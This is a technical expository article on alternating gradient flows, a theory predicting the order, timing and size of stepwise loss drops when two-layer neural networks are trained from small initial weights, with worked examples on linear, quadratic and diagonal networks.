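# Alternating gradient flows and the order in which two-layer neural networks learn features

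## Two-layer networks trained from small weights

Alternating gradient flows (AGF) is a theoretical framework for how a two-layer neural network learns when its weights start very close to zero. The loss, which measures the network's error, often falls in steps, with long, nearly flat stretches separated by sharp drops. At each drop, the network learns one more component of the function it has to compute. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the framework to predict which component the network learns next, how long the loss stays nearly flat first, and how far it then falls. The framework grew out of a decade of work on simpler networks, and much of the mechanism already appears in a model with only two weights.

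### The network, the loss and gradient flow

A two-layer network is a sum of simple units called neurons:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁ · x) + a₂σ(w₂ · x) + … + a_H σ(w_H · x)

Neuron i takes the inner product of the input vector x with its input weight vector wᵢ, applies a fixed activation function σ, and multiplies the result by an output weight aᵢ. If σ is the identity, the network is linear. ReLU, the most familiar nonlinear choice, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A quadratic network uses σ(z) = z². The theory requires σ(0) = 0, which holds for all three.

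Training adjusts the weights to bring f close to a target function y. The difference r(x) = y(x) − f(x) is the residual, the part of the target that the network still gets wrong, and the squared loss is half the average of r(x)² over the inputs. Gradient descent lowers this loss by moving the weights in small steps along its negative gradient. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights move continuously in time. For a network with a single output, it gives

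daᵢ/dt = average of r(x) σ(wᵢ · x)

dwᵢ/dt = aᵢ × average of r(x) σ′(wᵢ · x) x

The other neurons appear in these equations only through r, so one neuron can influence another only by changing what remains to be fitted. AGF relies heavily on this.

### Why small weights produce a plateau

When every weight is zero, the right-hand side of the first equation vanishes because σ(0) = 0, and that of the second vanishes because aᵢ = 0. The origin is therefore a critical point, and gradient flow that starts exactly there stays there. It is usually a saddle, meaning a critical point from which the loss decreases in at least one direction. If a neuron pointing in some direction would correlate with the target, adding a little of that neuron lowers the loss.

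When the initialization scale α, the typical size of the initial weights, is small, the network starts close to this saddle. Small weights produce small gradients, so the weights grow slowly in absolute terms. The output is even smaller than the weights because it involves a product of them. The loss therefore hardly changes during this period, which is the first plateau.

Later plateaus have the same origin. If any subset of the neurons is at a critical point of the loss for those neurons alone, and the rest are set to zero, the zeroed neurons have no gradient, so the whole configuration is a critical point for the full network too. Kunin and colleagues point out that there are 2^H ways to split H neurons like this, so the landscape can have exponentially many places where training slows down.

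### One linear neuron, solved exactly

The smallest example has one input and one linear neuron, f(x) = uvx. Scale the input so that the average of x² is 1, and let s be the average of x·y(x), the correlation between input and target, which we can assume is positive. The loss is then ½(s − uv)² plus a constant, and gradient flow gives

du/dt = v(s − uv),  dv/dt = u(s − uv)

Multiplying the first equation by u and the second by v gives the same right-hand side, so u² − v² stays constant throughout training. Weights that start balanced, with u = v = α, therefore remain equal. Their product m = uv obeys

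dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

This is the logistic equation. While the product m is far below s, it grows exponentially, as α²e^(2st), and each weight grows as αe^(st). As m approaches s, the factor (s − m) shrinks to zero and the growth stops. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equation in closed form in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. In their solution, m reaches half its final value at time (1/2s) ln(s/α² − 1), which is roughly log(1/α) divided by s for small α.

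When s = 1, the halfway point comes at about 6.9 units of time for α = 0.001 and about 13.8 for α = 0.000001. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes about 2.2 units in both cases. Shrinking the initial weights therefore lengthens the plateau without changing the duration of the drop. If we measure time in units of log(1/α), the curve approaches a vertical step at time 1/s as α goes to zero. AGF uses a similar rescaling to keep the times of the drops finite in this limit.

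The example also shows why the origin is a saddle rather than a local maximum of the loss. If training starts with v = −u, both weights shrink and gradient flow converges to the origin. A random start misses that line with probability one, but training can be slower if it starts close to the line.

The logarithm is specific to outputs that involve a product of two weights. For linear networks with L > 2 layers of weights, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, found an escape time of order α^−(L−2), which grows much faster as α shrinks. The learning time also depends on the target. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replaced a two-layer nonlinear network with a few scalar equations. In their reduced model, the learning time is logarithmic in the initial weight for a linear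 target but inversely proportional to it for a quadratic one. They did not derive the equations rigorously from the network, but the predicted times agree well with those they measured in real networks.

With several inputs, a neuron's weight vector has a direction as well as a length, and the direction can change a lot while the loss stays flat. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) showed that direction and length change at different times in a linear network with uncorrelated inputs and a particular random initialization. The directions align with those of the data during the initial plateau in the loss, in a time that does not depend on the initialization scale. The magnitudes grow and the loss falls later, after a time proportional to the logarithm of the inverse scale.

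### The kernel regime

Large initial weights produce a quite different kind of training, and the one-neuron model covers this case too. Start with u = A, a large number, and v = 0, so that the output is zero as before. The equations above give

dm/dt = (u² + v²)(s − m)

To fit the target, v only needs to grow to about s/A, which is small, and u barely changes. The factor u² + v² therefore stays close to A², and the error decays exponentially from the start, with no plateau. From a small balanced start, the same factor begins near zero and grows with the weights, so learning is delayed and then sudden.

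In a general network the corresponding object is the tangent kernel, which measures, for each pair of inputs, how much a gradient step on one changes the output on the other. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) uses "kernel regime" for training during which this kernel stays essentially fixed. The network then behaves like a linear model built on the features its random initial weights provide. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) called the same behaviour lazy training and traced it to the scale of the model instead of its width. Almost any parametric model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

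In one of their experiments, a small "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons generates the data, and a wider "student" network learns from it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with 200 student neurons in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weight vectors grew and clustered around the three teacher directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, but the loss still fell. The student can therefore fit the data without learning the teacher's features, but learning them does affect how well it generalizes. In 100 dimensions, Chizat and colleagues found that error on new data rose as the initial weights got larger.

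Woodworth and colleagues studied the effect of the initialization scale α in a linear regression with more coefficients than data points, where each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights. Many solutions fit such data perfectly. As α grows, gradient flow approaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As α goes to zero, it approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few nonzero coefficients. If only k of d coefficients matter, the second solution needs on the order of k log d samples to generalize, while the first needs on the order of d. A polynomially large α is enough to come close to the first solution, but coming equally close to the second requires an exponentially small α. Theories of the small-weight limit, including AGF, may therefore describe experiments at practical scales only approximately.

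In an exactly solvable model from *Get rich quick* (2024), the scale of the initial weights and the balance between layers both affect how much feature learning occurs. The paper reports that linear networks learn features rapidly only from balanced weights, whereas nonlinear networks can speed up when their earlier layers learn faster. AGF concerns networks with small initial weights, which start near a saddle and far from any solution.

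### What "feature" means here

In the talk *An Introduction to the Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Kunin (2025) informally described a feature as a representation of data that a model uses to make predictions. In AGF, the term refers more narrowly to the component of the target function that the network learns at one drop in the loss. In a linear network with one neuron per input coordinate, this component is a single regression coefficient. In a fully connected linear network, it is a singular mode, which is a matched pair of an input pattern and an output pattern. In a quadratic network that learns addition modulo a number, it is a Fourier frequency.

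Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, mostly use "feature" differently. Many use it to mean a direction in the space of a network's internal activations that represents a concept, an idea that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats as a useful approximation with known exceptions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists other uses, including the dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that breaks activations into many rarely active parts) and the components of a circuit. These are all parts of a network that a researcher can intervene on, whereas an AGF feature is a part of the target function that the network learns at a particular time. The two senses can overlap, as when the neurons of a trained network carry individual Fourier frequencies, but a drop in the loss does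 not by itself guarantee that the network contains a single interpretable direction.

### Earlier work on stepwise learning

In their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues studied a linear network with many inputs and outputs. They assumed uncorrelated inputs and decomposed the correlations between inputs and outputs into singular modes, each with its own strength s. If the initial weights are specially arranged, the modes do not interact, and each follows the logistic equation above. Stronger modes finish sooner. With α = 0.000001, a mode of strength 2 reaches its halfway point at about 7.1 units of time and a mode of strength 1 at about 13.8, so the total loss falls in steps. Simulations from small random weights stayed close to these curves. A nonlinear network with tanh activations also stayed close to them on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues cautioned that this network's agreement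 probably depended on the problem.

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) studied ReLU networks in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*. A ReLU neuron responds only to the training points on one side of a boundary, and those points alone determine how gradient flow moves it. A boundary can divide a finite data set in only finitely many ways. Maennel and colleagues showed that, from vanishingly small weights, the weight vectors first gather in a few directions fixed by the data, and the loss stays almost constant until they have done so. A larger network does not enlarge the set of functions that can result. When they trained 200 hidden neurons on five points in a zigzag, small initial weights usually gave linear interpolation, while larger ones gave more complicated curves.

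In their limit, for some data sets with only positive targets, every neuron that survives the first phase points in the same direction, so the network is no more expressive than a single neuron. With small but finite weights, however, some neurons still point in other directions and can become useful once the residual has changed. Maennel and colleagues modelled this with a procedure that already resembles AGF, adding neurons one at a time, each with tiny weights, and training to convergence after each addition.

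Jacot and colleagues gave the staircase its usual geometric description in 2021. They conjectured that, as the initial weights of a deep linear network shrink to zero, gradient flow travels from the origin through a sequence of saddles, and the rank of the network's overall linear map increases until the map fits the data. When they trained a four-layer network to complete a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, the loss curve showed three plateaus. They proved only the first step, from the origin to a saddle of rank one. The proof does not extend further because the flow might reach the next saddle along an unfavorable direction, and the random initialization does not rule this out.

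Later work covered particular cases. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that formal results existed for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific kinds of training data. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) reports that all earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on an equivalence to linear ones. Turnbull and colleagues explain why nonlinear networks are harder to analyze. In a linear network, the weights combine into one matrix, and a change of coordinates can separate its modes, but a nonlinearity applied to each neuron prevents this.

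Before 2025, researchers had separate analyses, each with its own assumptions about the activation function, the data or the training procedure. They had no common rule for predicting which feature a nonlinear two-layer network would learn next from its data, when it would learn it, and what the loss would be afterward. AGF is an attempt at such a rule, but in April 2026 Simon and colleagues, including Kunin, still wrote of nonlinear models in general that "no unified framework has emerged."

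## Utility: which way a dormant neuron turns, and when it activates

Kunin and colleagues divide a network's neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are so close to zero that they hardly affect the output, and active ones, whose weights are large enough to shape it. These splits give rise to the critical points described earlier. One split can yield several critical points because the active neurons may be able to settle in more than one arrangement.

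AGF concerns the critical points at which the active neurons have reached a local minimum of their own loss. Those neurons no longer move, so the network can leave the plateau only through its dormant ones. Predicting the next drop therefore requires a measure of how useful a dormant neuron would be and equations for how its weights change in response.

### Utility and kappa

Let θ stand for all the weights of one neuron, w and a together, and let r(x) now mean the target minus the output of the active neurons alone. The utility of a dormant neuron is

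U(θ) = average of r(x) × aσ(w · x)

If the network has several outputs, an inner product replaces the multiplication. Utility measures how well the neuron's output matches the part of the target that the active neurons haven't fit. If it is positive, adding a small amount of that neuron lowers the loss. Reversing the sign of the weight *a* reverses the sign of the utility, so if any choice of weights gives a nonzero utility, some choice gives a positive one and the critical point is a saddle.

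Similar quantities appear in earlier work. *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2024) uses a "neural correlation function", which measures the correlation between a fixed vector and the network's output. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) extends the idea to deeper networks.

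The number κ (kappa) describes how quickly utility shrinks as the weights approach zero. Halving all the weights of a linear or ReLU neuron divides its utility by four, because the output is a product of two weights, so κ = 2. For a quadratic neuron, the output weight multiplies the square of an input weight, so halving the weights divides the utility by eight, and κ = 3. Utility scales as the κ-th power of the length of θ, and this rule is exact for these three activations. For other activations, κ is the order of the leading term in an expansion around zero, and the rule holds only for small weights.

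Keeping only the leading term can hide part of the target. A tanh neuron with small weights is almost linear, so its utility reflects only the linear correlation between the inputs and the residual. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) studied networks with one output and a target that is a sum of several nonlinear features. They showed that if the activation is smooth and has a positive slope at zero, the network leaves the first saddle along a single direction. Its overlaps with all the features grow together, in proportions that the target and the input covariance fix in advance. The first drop in the loss therefore need not correspond to any one of those features.

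### Equations for direction and length

Gradient flow moves a dormant neuron's weights in the direction that most increases the match between its output and the full residual. The full residual is r(x) minus the outputs of all dormant neurons. These outputs are tiny, so AGF drops them, and the flow becomes dθ/dt = ∇U(θ).

Let ρ be the length of θ, also called its norm, and let θ̂ = θ/ρ be its direction. Because utility scales as ρ^κ, its gradient scales as ρ^(κ−1). The part of the gradient that points along θ changes the length. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, this part equals κU(θ̂) when θ has length one. The part perpendicular to θ rotates it. A given sideways step turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one, so the rotation rate has one power of ρ fewer:

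dθ̂/dt = ρ^(κ−2) × the part of ∇U(θ̂) perpendicular to θ̂

dρ/dt = κρ^(κ−1) U(θ̂)

In the first equation, the neuron's direction follows the utility's gradient uphill on the unit sphere. U(θ̂) therefore never decreases while the residual stays fixed, and the direction usually settles at a local maximum. This may not be the global maximum, since a neuron that starts near a lower peak can end up there. In the second equation, U(θ̂) acts as a growth rate, so the neuron grows when U(θ̂) is positive and shrinks when U(θ̂) is negative.

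The linear neuron f(x) = uvx from the previous section shows both effects. Its utility at the origin is suv, with s again the correlation between input and target. If the two weights make an angle φ, so that u = ρ cos φ and v = ρ sin φ, the equations become

dφ/dt = s cos 2φ,  dρ/dt = sρ sin 2φ

A neuron that starts with v = 0 has φ = 0 and zero utility, so at first it turns without growing. As φ approaches 45 degrees, the two weights become equal, the utility approaches its maximum of s/2, and the length grows as e^(st), the same rate as in the exact solution. A neuron that starts close to v = −u is slow to activate because its utility is negative at first. It shrinks as it turns until its utility becomes positive, and then it grows.

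### What the equations assume

The equations for each dormant neuron ignore the other neurons. This is a good approximation at the start, because the neglected outputs of H neurons of length about α add up to at most about Hα^κ, which is 0.001 for a thousand neurons with α = 0.001 and κ = 2. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same independence for quadratic neurons with small initial weights. They used cross-entropy, a classification loss, so the result does not depend on the squared loss.

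The approximation is weakest just before a drop in the loss, when several neurons may be growing toward the same feature and their combined output is no longer small. Fully connected linear networks are also difficult because many different sets of neurons compute the same linear map. Kunin and colleagues found that individual neurons are the wrong unit for these networks, and applied AGF to a set of orthogonal directions instead.

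AGF also assumes that the residual is frozen between drops, which requires the active neurons to finish adjusting before the next dormant neuron becomes large. In the limit of vanishing weights they do, because the plateaus become arbitrarily long while a typical drop does not. At practical scales they can fail to finish in time. In slides on AGF, Kunin (2025) noted that loss curves on natural data often show no visible steps even at very small initialization scales, such as when a two-layer ReLU network is trained on CIFAR-10 images. He wrote that the drops "bleed together", and many small steps can add up to a smooth decline. A dormant neuron in such a run responds to a residual that keeps changing, so the equations with a fixed r(x) are at best a rough approximation.

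Even in the limit, one must prove that a new neuron leaves the earlier fit intact, because it may also respond to data points the network has already fitted. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) had to prove that this does not substantially raise the loss on those points. They regard AGF as a set of high-level intuitions that "fall short of a complete and rigorous characterization". The slides likewise call AGF an ansatz (an assumed form for the solution) and list a general proof as future work.

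The remaining assumption is that a dormant neuron's direction changes much faster than its length ρ. Kunin and colleagues justify this by noting that the rotation rate scales as ρ^(κ−2) and the growth rate as ρ^(κ−1), which is much smaller when ρ is small. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because a small absolute change can still be large relative to a very short vector. The relative growth rate, (1/ρ)dρ/dt, is κρ^(κ−2)U(θ̂), which has the same power of ρ as the rotation rate.

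A neuron therefore does much of its turning while its length changes by only a modest factor. A neuron that starts at length 0.001 must grow a thousandfold to become active, so it will usually be well aligned by then. *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles* supports this for networks with κ = 2. It proves that, from a sufficiently small start, the weights either stay approximately zero or come close to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained maximum of the correlation function. It also proves a similar result near certain later saddles. Neither the growth argument nor these proofs show how much of the plateau the turning takes up, which depends on κ.

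### From utility to jump time

The length equation can be solved once the utility along the neuron's path is known. Kunin and colleagues define the accumulated utility

S(t) = κ × the integral of U(θ̂) from time 0 to t

If the neuron starts with length ρ₀, its later length is

ρ(t) = ρ₀e^(S(t)) for κ = 2

ρ(t) = 1/(1/ρ₀ − S(t)) for κ = 3

For κ = 2, a neuron with constant utility grows exponentially, so each doubling of its length takes the same time. For κ = 3, growth is slow at first and then explosive, and the first doubling takes about half of the total time to activation. For any κ above 2, ρ^(−(κ−2)) falls linearly with S, at a rate of κ − 2.

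The neuron becomes active when its length reaches one. This happens when S reaches a threshold c that depends only on the starting length:

c = ln(1/ρ₀) for κ = 2

c = (ρ₀^(−(κ−2)) − 1)/(κ − 2) for κ > 2

A neuron's jump time is the time at which S first equals c. AGF computes a jump time for every dormant neuron, and the neuron with the earliest one activates next. The active neurons then minimise the loss together, which changes the residual and so the utility of every neuron still dormant.

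The threshold of length one is a convention, and for κ = 2 the choice makes a noticeable difference at practical scales. From a starting length of 0.001, S must reach 6.9 for the neuron to grow to length one, but only 4.6 for it to grow to length 0.1. For κ = 3, the corresponding values are 999 and 990. In both cases the relative difference vanishes as the starting weights go to zero.

The remaining dormant neurons keep the lengths and directions they had at the jump. One that had almost reached the threshold can activate soon afterward even if its utility under the new residual is modest, so the current utilities alone do not determine the order of later drops. Town and colleagues identify this carryover from one saddle to the next as one of the main difficulties in their proof. They track each neuron's length through ln ρ divided by ln(1/α), which starts at −1 and reaches 0 when the neuron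 activates. In the limit, this quantity rises linearly during each plateau, and its slope changes at each drop.

Computing S exactly requires the neuron's whole path across the sphere, which is rarely available in closed form, but S is easier to bound. If U* is the largest utility of any direction, S is at most κU*t, so the jump time is at least c/(κU*). For κ > 2, Kunin and colleagues leave out the −1 in c, a negligible change when the starting weights are small. The lower bound is close to the true jump time if the neuron reaches its best direction quickly.

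### Accelerated time and the alignment theorem

As α goes to zero, every threshold c goes to infinity, and so do the jump times. To get a finite limit, Kunin and colleagues speed up training by setting the learning rate to the average of c over the random initialization. This defines accelerated time, in which a typical neuron activates when its accumulated utility reaches about one. The speed-up grows as log(1/α) for κ = 2 and as α^(−(κ−2)) for κ > 2.

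Rawal and DeWeese showed that, for the first escape, the logarithmic and power-law waiting times of linear networks persist in deep networks with smooth activations. But these times depend on the number of layers that start small instead of the total depth.

A scaling theorem in the AGF paper shows how alignment time depends on the size of a neuron's starting weights. If all the starting weights are multiplied by α, the neuron turns through the same sequence of directions but takes α^(−(κ−2)) times as long. For κ = 2 this factor is one, so turning takes a fixed amount of ordinary time while the plateau grows as log(1/α). The share of the plateau spent turning therefore shrinks to zero as α approaches zero. For κ > 2, the turning time and the plateau grow by the same power of 1/α, so the share does not shrink. Kunin and colleagues conclude that alignment is instantaneous in accelerated time,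 for almost every starting point, if and only if κ = 2.

Two neurons that start with an output weight of zero illustrate the difference. The figures are calculated here and do not come from the AGF paper. For a linear neuron with s = 1 and starting length 0.001, the lower bound on the jump time is 6.91, and the true value under the dormant-neuron equations is 7.25. As the starting length shrinks, the gap stays at half the logarithm of 2 while the lower bound grows, so the ratio of the true value to the bound tends to one. A quadratic neuron with a single input has utility gaw², where g is the average of r(x)x². For this neuron, the same equations give a jump time about 1.28 times the lower bound, and this ratio stays the same as the starting length goes to zero.

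The theorem limits what AGF can predict in closed form. Kunin and colleagues assume instantaneous alignment to obtain formulas for the jump times in their two examples with κ = 3, a linear transformer and a quadratic network that learns modular addition, and they present the results as lower bounds. They also ran AGF numerically without this assumption, using the same starting weights as the trained networks, and the simulated curves followed training closely.

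In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by changing the training dynamics. Their networks learn to combine k elements of a mathematical group, and modular addition is the case of a cyclic group with k = 2. Here κ = k + 1. They give each neuron its own learning rate, proportional to ρ^(1−k), which cancels the factor ρ^(κ−2) in both the rotation and the relative growth. Direction and length then behave as they do for κ = 2. This simplifies the analysis but removes the advantage that a larger starting length gives under ordinary gradient flow, where all neurons share one learning rate.

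### A race between two neurons

An illustrative calculation, again not from the papers, shows how large that advantage can be. Neuron A has a constant utility of 0.5 and a starting length of 0.001. Neuron B has a lower utility, 0.4, but a greater starting length, 0.0015. Each neuron's jump time is c/(κU).

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | First to activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| Starting length | 0.001 | 0.0015 | |
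| Jump time, κ = 2 | 6.9 | 8.1 | A |
| Jump time, κ = 3 | 666 | 555 | B |

For κ = 2, B's threshold depends on the logarithm of its starting length, so starting 50% longer lowers the threshold by only 6%. B would have to start about four times as long as A to activate first. For κ = 3, the jump time is almost exactly 1/(3Uρ₀), so starting length matters as much as utility, and B can offset its lower utility by starting 1.25 times as long as A.

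Shrinking the initial weights favors the neuron with the higher utility only when κ = 2. If both starting lengths are a thousand times smaller, the jump times become 13.8 and 16.8, and B would need to start about 16 times as long as A to activate first. As the initial weights approach zero, any fixed ratio of starting lengths stops mattering, and the neuron with the higher utility activates first. For κ = 3, both jump times become about a thousand times longer and B still activates first, because accelerated time rescales the gap between the jump times without removing it.

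When the first neuron activates, the other is also much shorter for κ = 3 than for κ = 2. For κ = 2, B has already reached length 0.38 when A activates, so B's output is no longer negligible and treating the residual as frozen is a poor approximation. For κ = 3, A has reached only 0.006 when B activates. At the same starting scale, dormant and active neurons are therefore much more cleanly separated for κ = 3, even though the order depends more on chance.

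### Many neurons per feature

Real networks usually have many neurons that could learn the same feature, and the order in which features are learned depends on the fastest neuron for each. If each feature has only one candidate neuron, an unlucky start can considerably delay an important feature. With many candidates, each feature is likely to have at least one neuron with a favorable start, so the fastest jump times should depend less on luck and more on utility. This argument is plausible but not proven. Features can also differ in how many starting directions lead to them, and those with more candidates have an advantage separate from utility.

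A neuron's random starting direction can matter more than its starting length. In the modular addition experiment by Kunin and colleagues, each neuron has 60 random weights. If these have the same variance, the starting length typically varies by only about 9% between neurons. The starting directions vary much more. Because alignment takes a lasting share of the plateau when κ = 3, a neuron that starts close to a useful direction keeps part of its lead.

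He and colleagues analysed this effect within single neurons. Their inputs are one-hot vectors, with a single entry equal to one and the rest zero, so every Fourier frequency is equally strong in the target and has the same maximal utility. In their gradient-flow analysis, all the frequencies in a neuron grow in parallel. The one that eventually dominates tends to start with a large magnitude and a small mismatch between the phases of its input and output weights. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism. Chance has much less influence when the frequencies differ in strength. Kunin and colleagues found that a frequency's maximal utility is proportional to the cube of its coefficient, so halving the coefficient reduces the utility to one eighth.

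Having many neurons also makes ties possible. For κ = 2, if all dormant neurons align with the same direction, they all reach the threshold at the same accelerated time in the limit, so none of them is clearly the first to activate. In a ReLU network with orthogonal data, the tied neurons can be treated as one. Town and colleagues note that neurons that initially respond to the same data points turn and grow together, and that their squared lengths add up to the squared length that a single such neuron would reach. Their theorem excludes such ties, but they expect the result to extend to this case.

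For κ = 3, a small difference in starting length separates two neurons much more than it does for κ = 2. Suppose two neurons have the same direction and a constant utility of 0.5, but one starts at length 0.001 and the other starts 1% shorter. When the first reaches length one, the second has reached only 0.09. With κ = 2 it would have reached 0.99. Kunin and colleagues nevertheless assume, in their analysis of modular addition, that a whole group of aligned neurons activates at once, and Marchetti and colleagues assume the same for group composition. A single quadratic neuron cannot fully learn a frequency, so more than one neuron has to contribute. The assumption makes it possible to solve for what the group learns, but it leaves out the period when the first neuron is active and the others are still growing.

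### Utility and the size of the loss drop

Utility determines how fast a neuron grows while it is small. It does not measure how far the loss will fall once the neuron has finished growing. Let Q be the average squared output of a neuron with length one. If the network adds m times that output, with the direction fixed and the active neurons unchanged, the loss changes by

−mU + ½m²Q

For very small m, the first term dominates, which is why utility governs the plateau. The second term limits how much of the neuron is worth adding. The best amount is m = U/Q, which lowers the loss by U²/(2Q). Two neurons with the same utility can therefore lower the loss by very different amounts. The one with the smaller Q must grow more to reach its best size, and it lowers the loss further.

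In linear regression with two uncorrelated inputs, the input with the higher utility can be the one that lowers the loss less when learned. In one example, the first input has variance 4 and a true coefficient of 1, and the second has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 3. With one linear neuron per input, the maximal utility is half the variance times the coefficient, which is 2 for the first input and 1.5 for the second. From equal small starting weights, the network learns the first coefficient earlier. Learning a coefficient lowers the loss by half the variance times the squared coefficient, which is 2 for the first input and 4.5 for the second.

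Utility also depends on the units of the inputs. Recording an input in units half as large doubles its values and halves its coefficient, so the target function and the achievable drop in the loss stay the same. But the correlation between that input and the target doubles, which doubles the utility, so the network learns the feature in about half the time from the same small starting weights.

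## The alternating procedure and the linear networks where it is tested

AGF predicts a whole training run by alternating between the equations for dormant neurons and ordinary training of the active ones. Kunin and colleagues drew partly on a 2011 theorem by Yuri Bakhtin about smooth dynamical systems that start at a critical point with vanishingly small noise. When time is suitably rescaled, such a system spends almost all its time at critical points and jumps between them. Gradient flow has no noise after its random start, so the theorem suggests the same behaviour for small-weight training but does not prove it.

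### The procedure

At the start every neuron is dormant and the residual is the whole target. AGF then repeats four steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns in the direction that most increases its utility, independently of the others, while AGF keeps track of its accumulated utility S.
2. When one neuron's S reaches its threshold, AGF records the jump time and moves that neuron to the active set.
3. The active neurons follow gradient flow on the loss together, with the dormant neurons set to zero, until they reach a local minimum. AGF records the new loss.
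4. AGF subtracts the active neurons' output from the target. This gives a new residual, and so a new utility for every dormant neuron.

The procedure stops when no dormant neurons remain or the whole network is at a local minimum of the loss. It outputs a list of jump times and loss levels, which together describe a staircase-shaped loss curve. Kunin and colleagues call step 3 cost minimisation.

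In step 3, the neurons that were already active start where the previous round left them, and the newly active neuron starts with the direction it reached while dormant. All of these neurons can move, so learning a new feature can change how the network uses the old ones. The remaining dormant neurons carry their lengths and directions into the next round.

Kunin and colleagues left open whether this procedure follows gradient flow in general as the initial weights approach zero, and no general proof seems to have appeared by December 2026. In linear networks, much of the calculation can be done by hand, and the results can be compared with what is known about gradient flow.

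### How an active neuron can become dormant again

Step 3 can also shrink an active neuron almost to nothing, in which case AGF returns it to the dormant set. A conserved quantity determines when this is possible. If utility scales exactly as the κ-th power of a neuron's length, gradient flow changes |w|² by κ − 1 units for every unit by which it changes a². The difference

D = (κ − 1)a² − |w|²

therefore stays constant throughout training. Kunin and colleagues deduce that the neuron's squared length can never fall below −D or D/(κ − 1), whichever is larger.

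A neuron with a large D cannot get close to the origin. But when the initial weights have size α, D is at most of order α², so an active neuron can shrink back to roughly its original size. Whether it does depends on the data.

A neuron must become dormant to change the sign of its output weight, because when a passes through zero, the squared length equals −D, which is of order α².

### Diagonal linear networks

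In a diagonal linear network, each neuron receives only one input coordinate:

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + … + u_d v_d x_d

The network performs linear regression with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and κ = 2. Let gᵢ be the average of r(x)xᵢ, which is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. The utility of neuron i is uᵢvᵢgᵢ. As with the single linear neuron, its maximum over weight vectors (uᵢ, vᵢ) of unit length is |gᵢ|/2.

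Here the accumulated utility has a closed form. Suppose that every uᵢ starts at √2α and every vᵢ at zero, and let Gᵢ be the integral of gᵢ over time. Gradient flow then gives

uᵢ = √2α cosh Gᵢ,  vᵢ = √2α sinh Gᵢ,  βᵢ = α² sinh 2Gᵢ

The squared length is 2α² cosh 2Gᵢ, so S = ½ ln cosh 2Gᵢ. For large Gᵢ, this is close to |Gᵢ| − ½ ln 2, where the constant reflects the alignment delay calculated earlier.

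The score of βᵢ is defined as zᵢ = Gᵢ/ln(1/α), the integral of gᵢ over accelerated time. For small α, the size of βᵢ is about ½α^(2−2|zᵢ|) when zᵢ is not close to zero. A coefficient whose score stays strictly between −1 and 1 therefore vanishes as α goes to zero. A coefficient can be positive in the limit only if its score is 1, and negative only if its score is −1.

This rule underlies the algorithm of Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*. The residual is constant on each plateau, so every score changes at a constant rate. The plateau ends when a score reaches 1 or −1 and its coefficient can no longer stay at zero. The network then jumps to the coefficients that minimise the loss under three constraints:

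- a coefficient with score 1 must be zero or positive
- a coefficient with score −1 must be zero or negative
- every other coefficient must be zero

Pesme and Flammarion proved that gradient flow converges to the resulting staircase as α goes to zero. In accelerated time, the convergence is uniform on any closed interval that contains no jump. The result holds whether there are more or fewer data points than coefficients. The inputs must satisfy a technical condition, which holds with probability one if they are drawn from a continuous distribution. Among the coefficients that minimise the loss, the final ones have the smallest sum of absolute values. The loss falls at every jump, so the network never visits the same saddle twice.

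The proof is difficult mainly because the limiting path is discontinuous. Pesme and Flammarion dealt with this by replacing time with the sum of elapsed time and distance travelled. With this new time variable, the coefficients move at a speed of at most one even during a jump, so the limit still includes the path between saddles. The proof also relies on the coefficients following a closed equation of their own, a mirror flow on a convex loss. Nonlinear networks do not generally have such an equation.

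Kunin and colleagues proved in Theorem 3.1 that AGF produces the same saddles and jump times as this algorithm as α goes to zero. In accelerated time, accumulated utility converges to the absolute value of the score, so both procedures activate the same coefficient at the same time. Cost minimisation also obeys the same sign constraints, because a coefficient can change sign only by returning to dormancy. The theorem compares two algorithms, and the link to actual training comes from Pesme and Flammarion's result.

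Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence. In Pesme and Flammarion's simulations, the agreement worsened quickly after each saddle, and one of their illustrations uses α = 10⁻¹²⁰. At α = 0.001, a coefficient with a score of 0.8 has a size of about 0.03, which may not be negligible.

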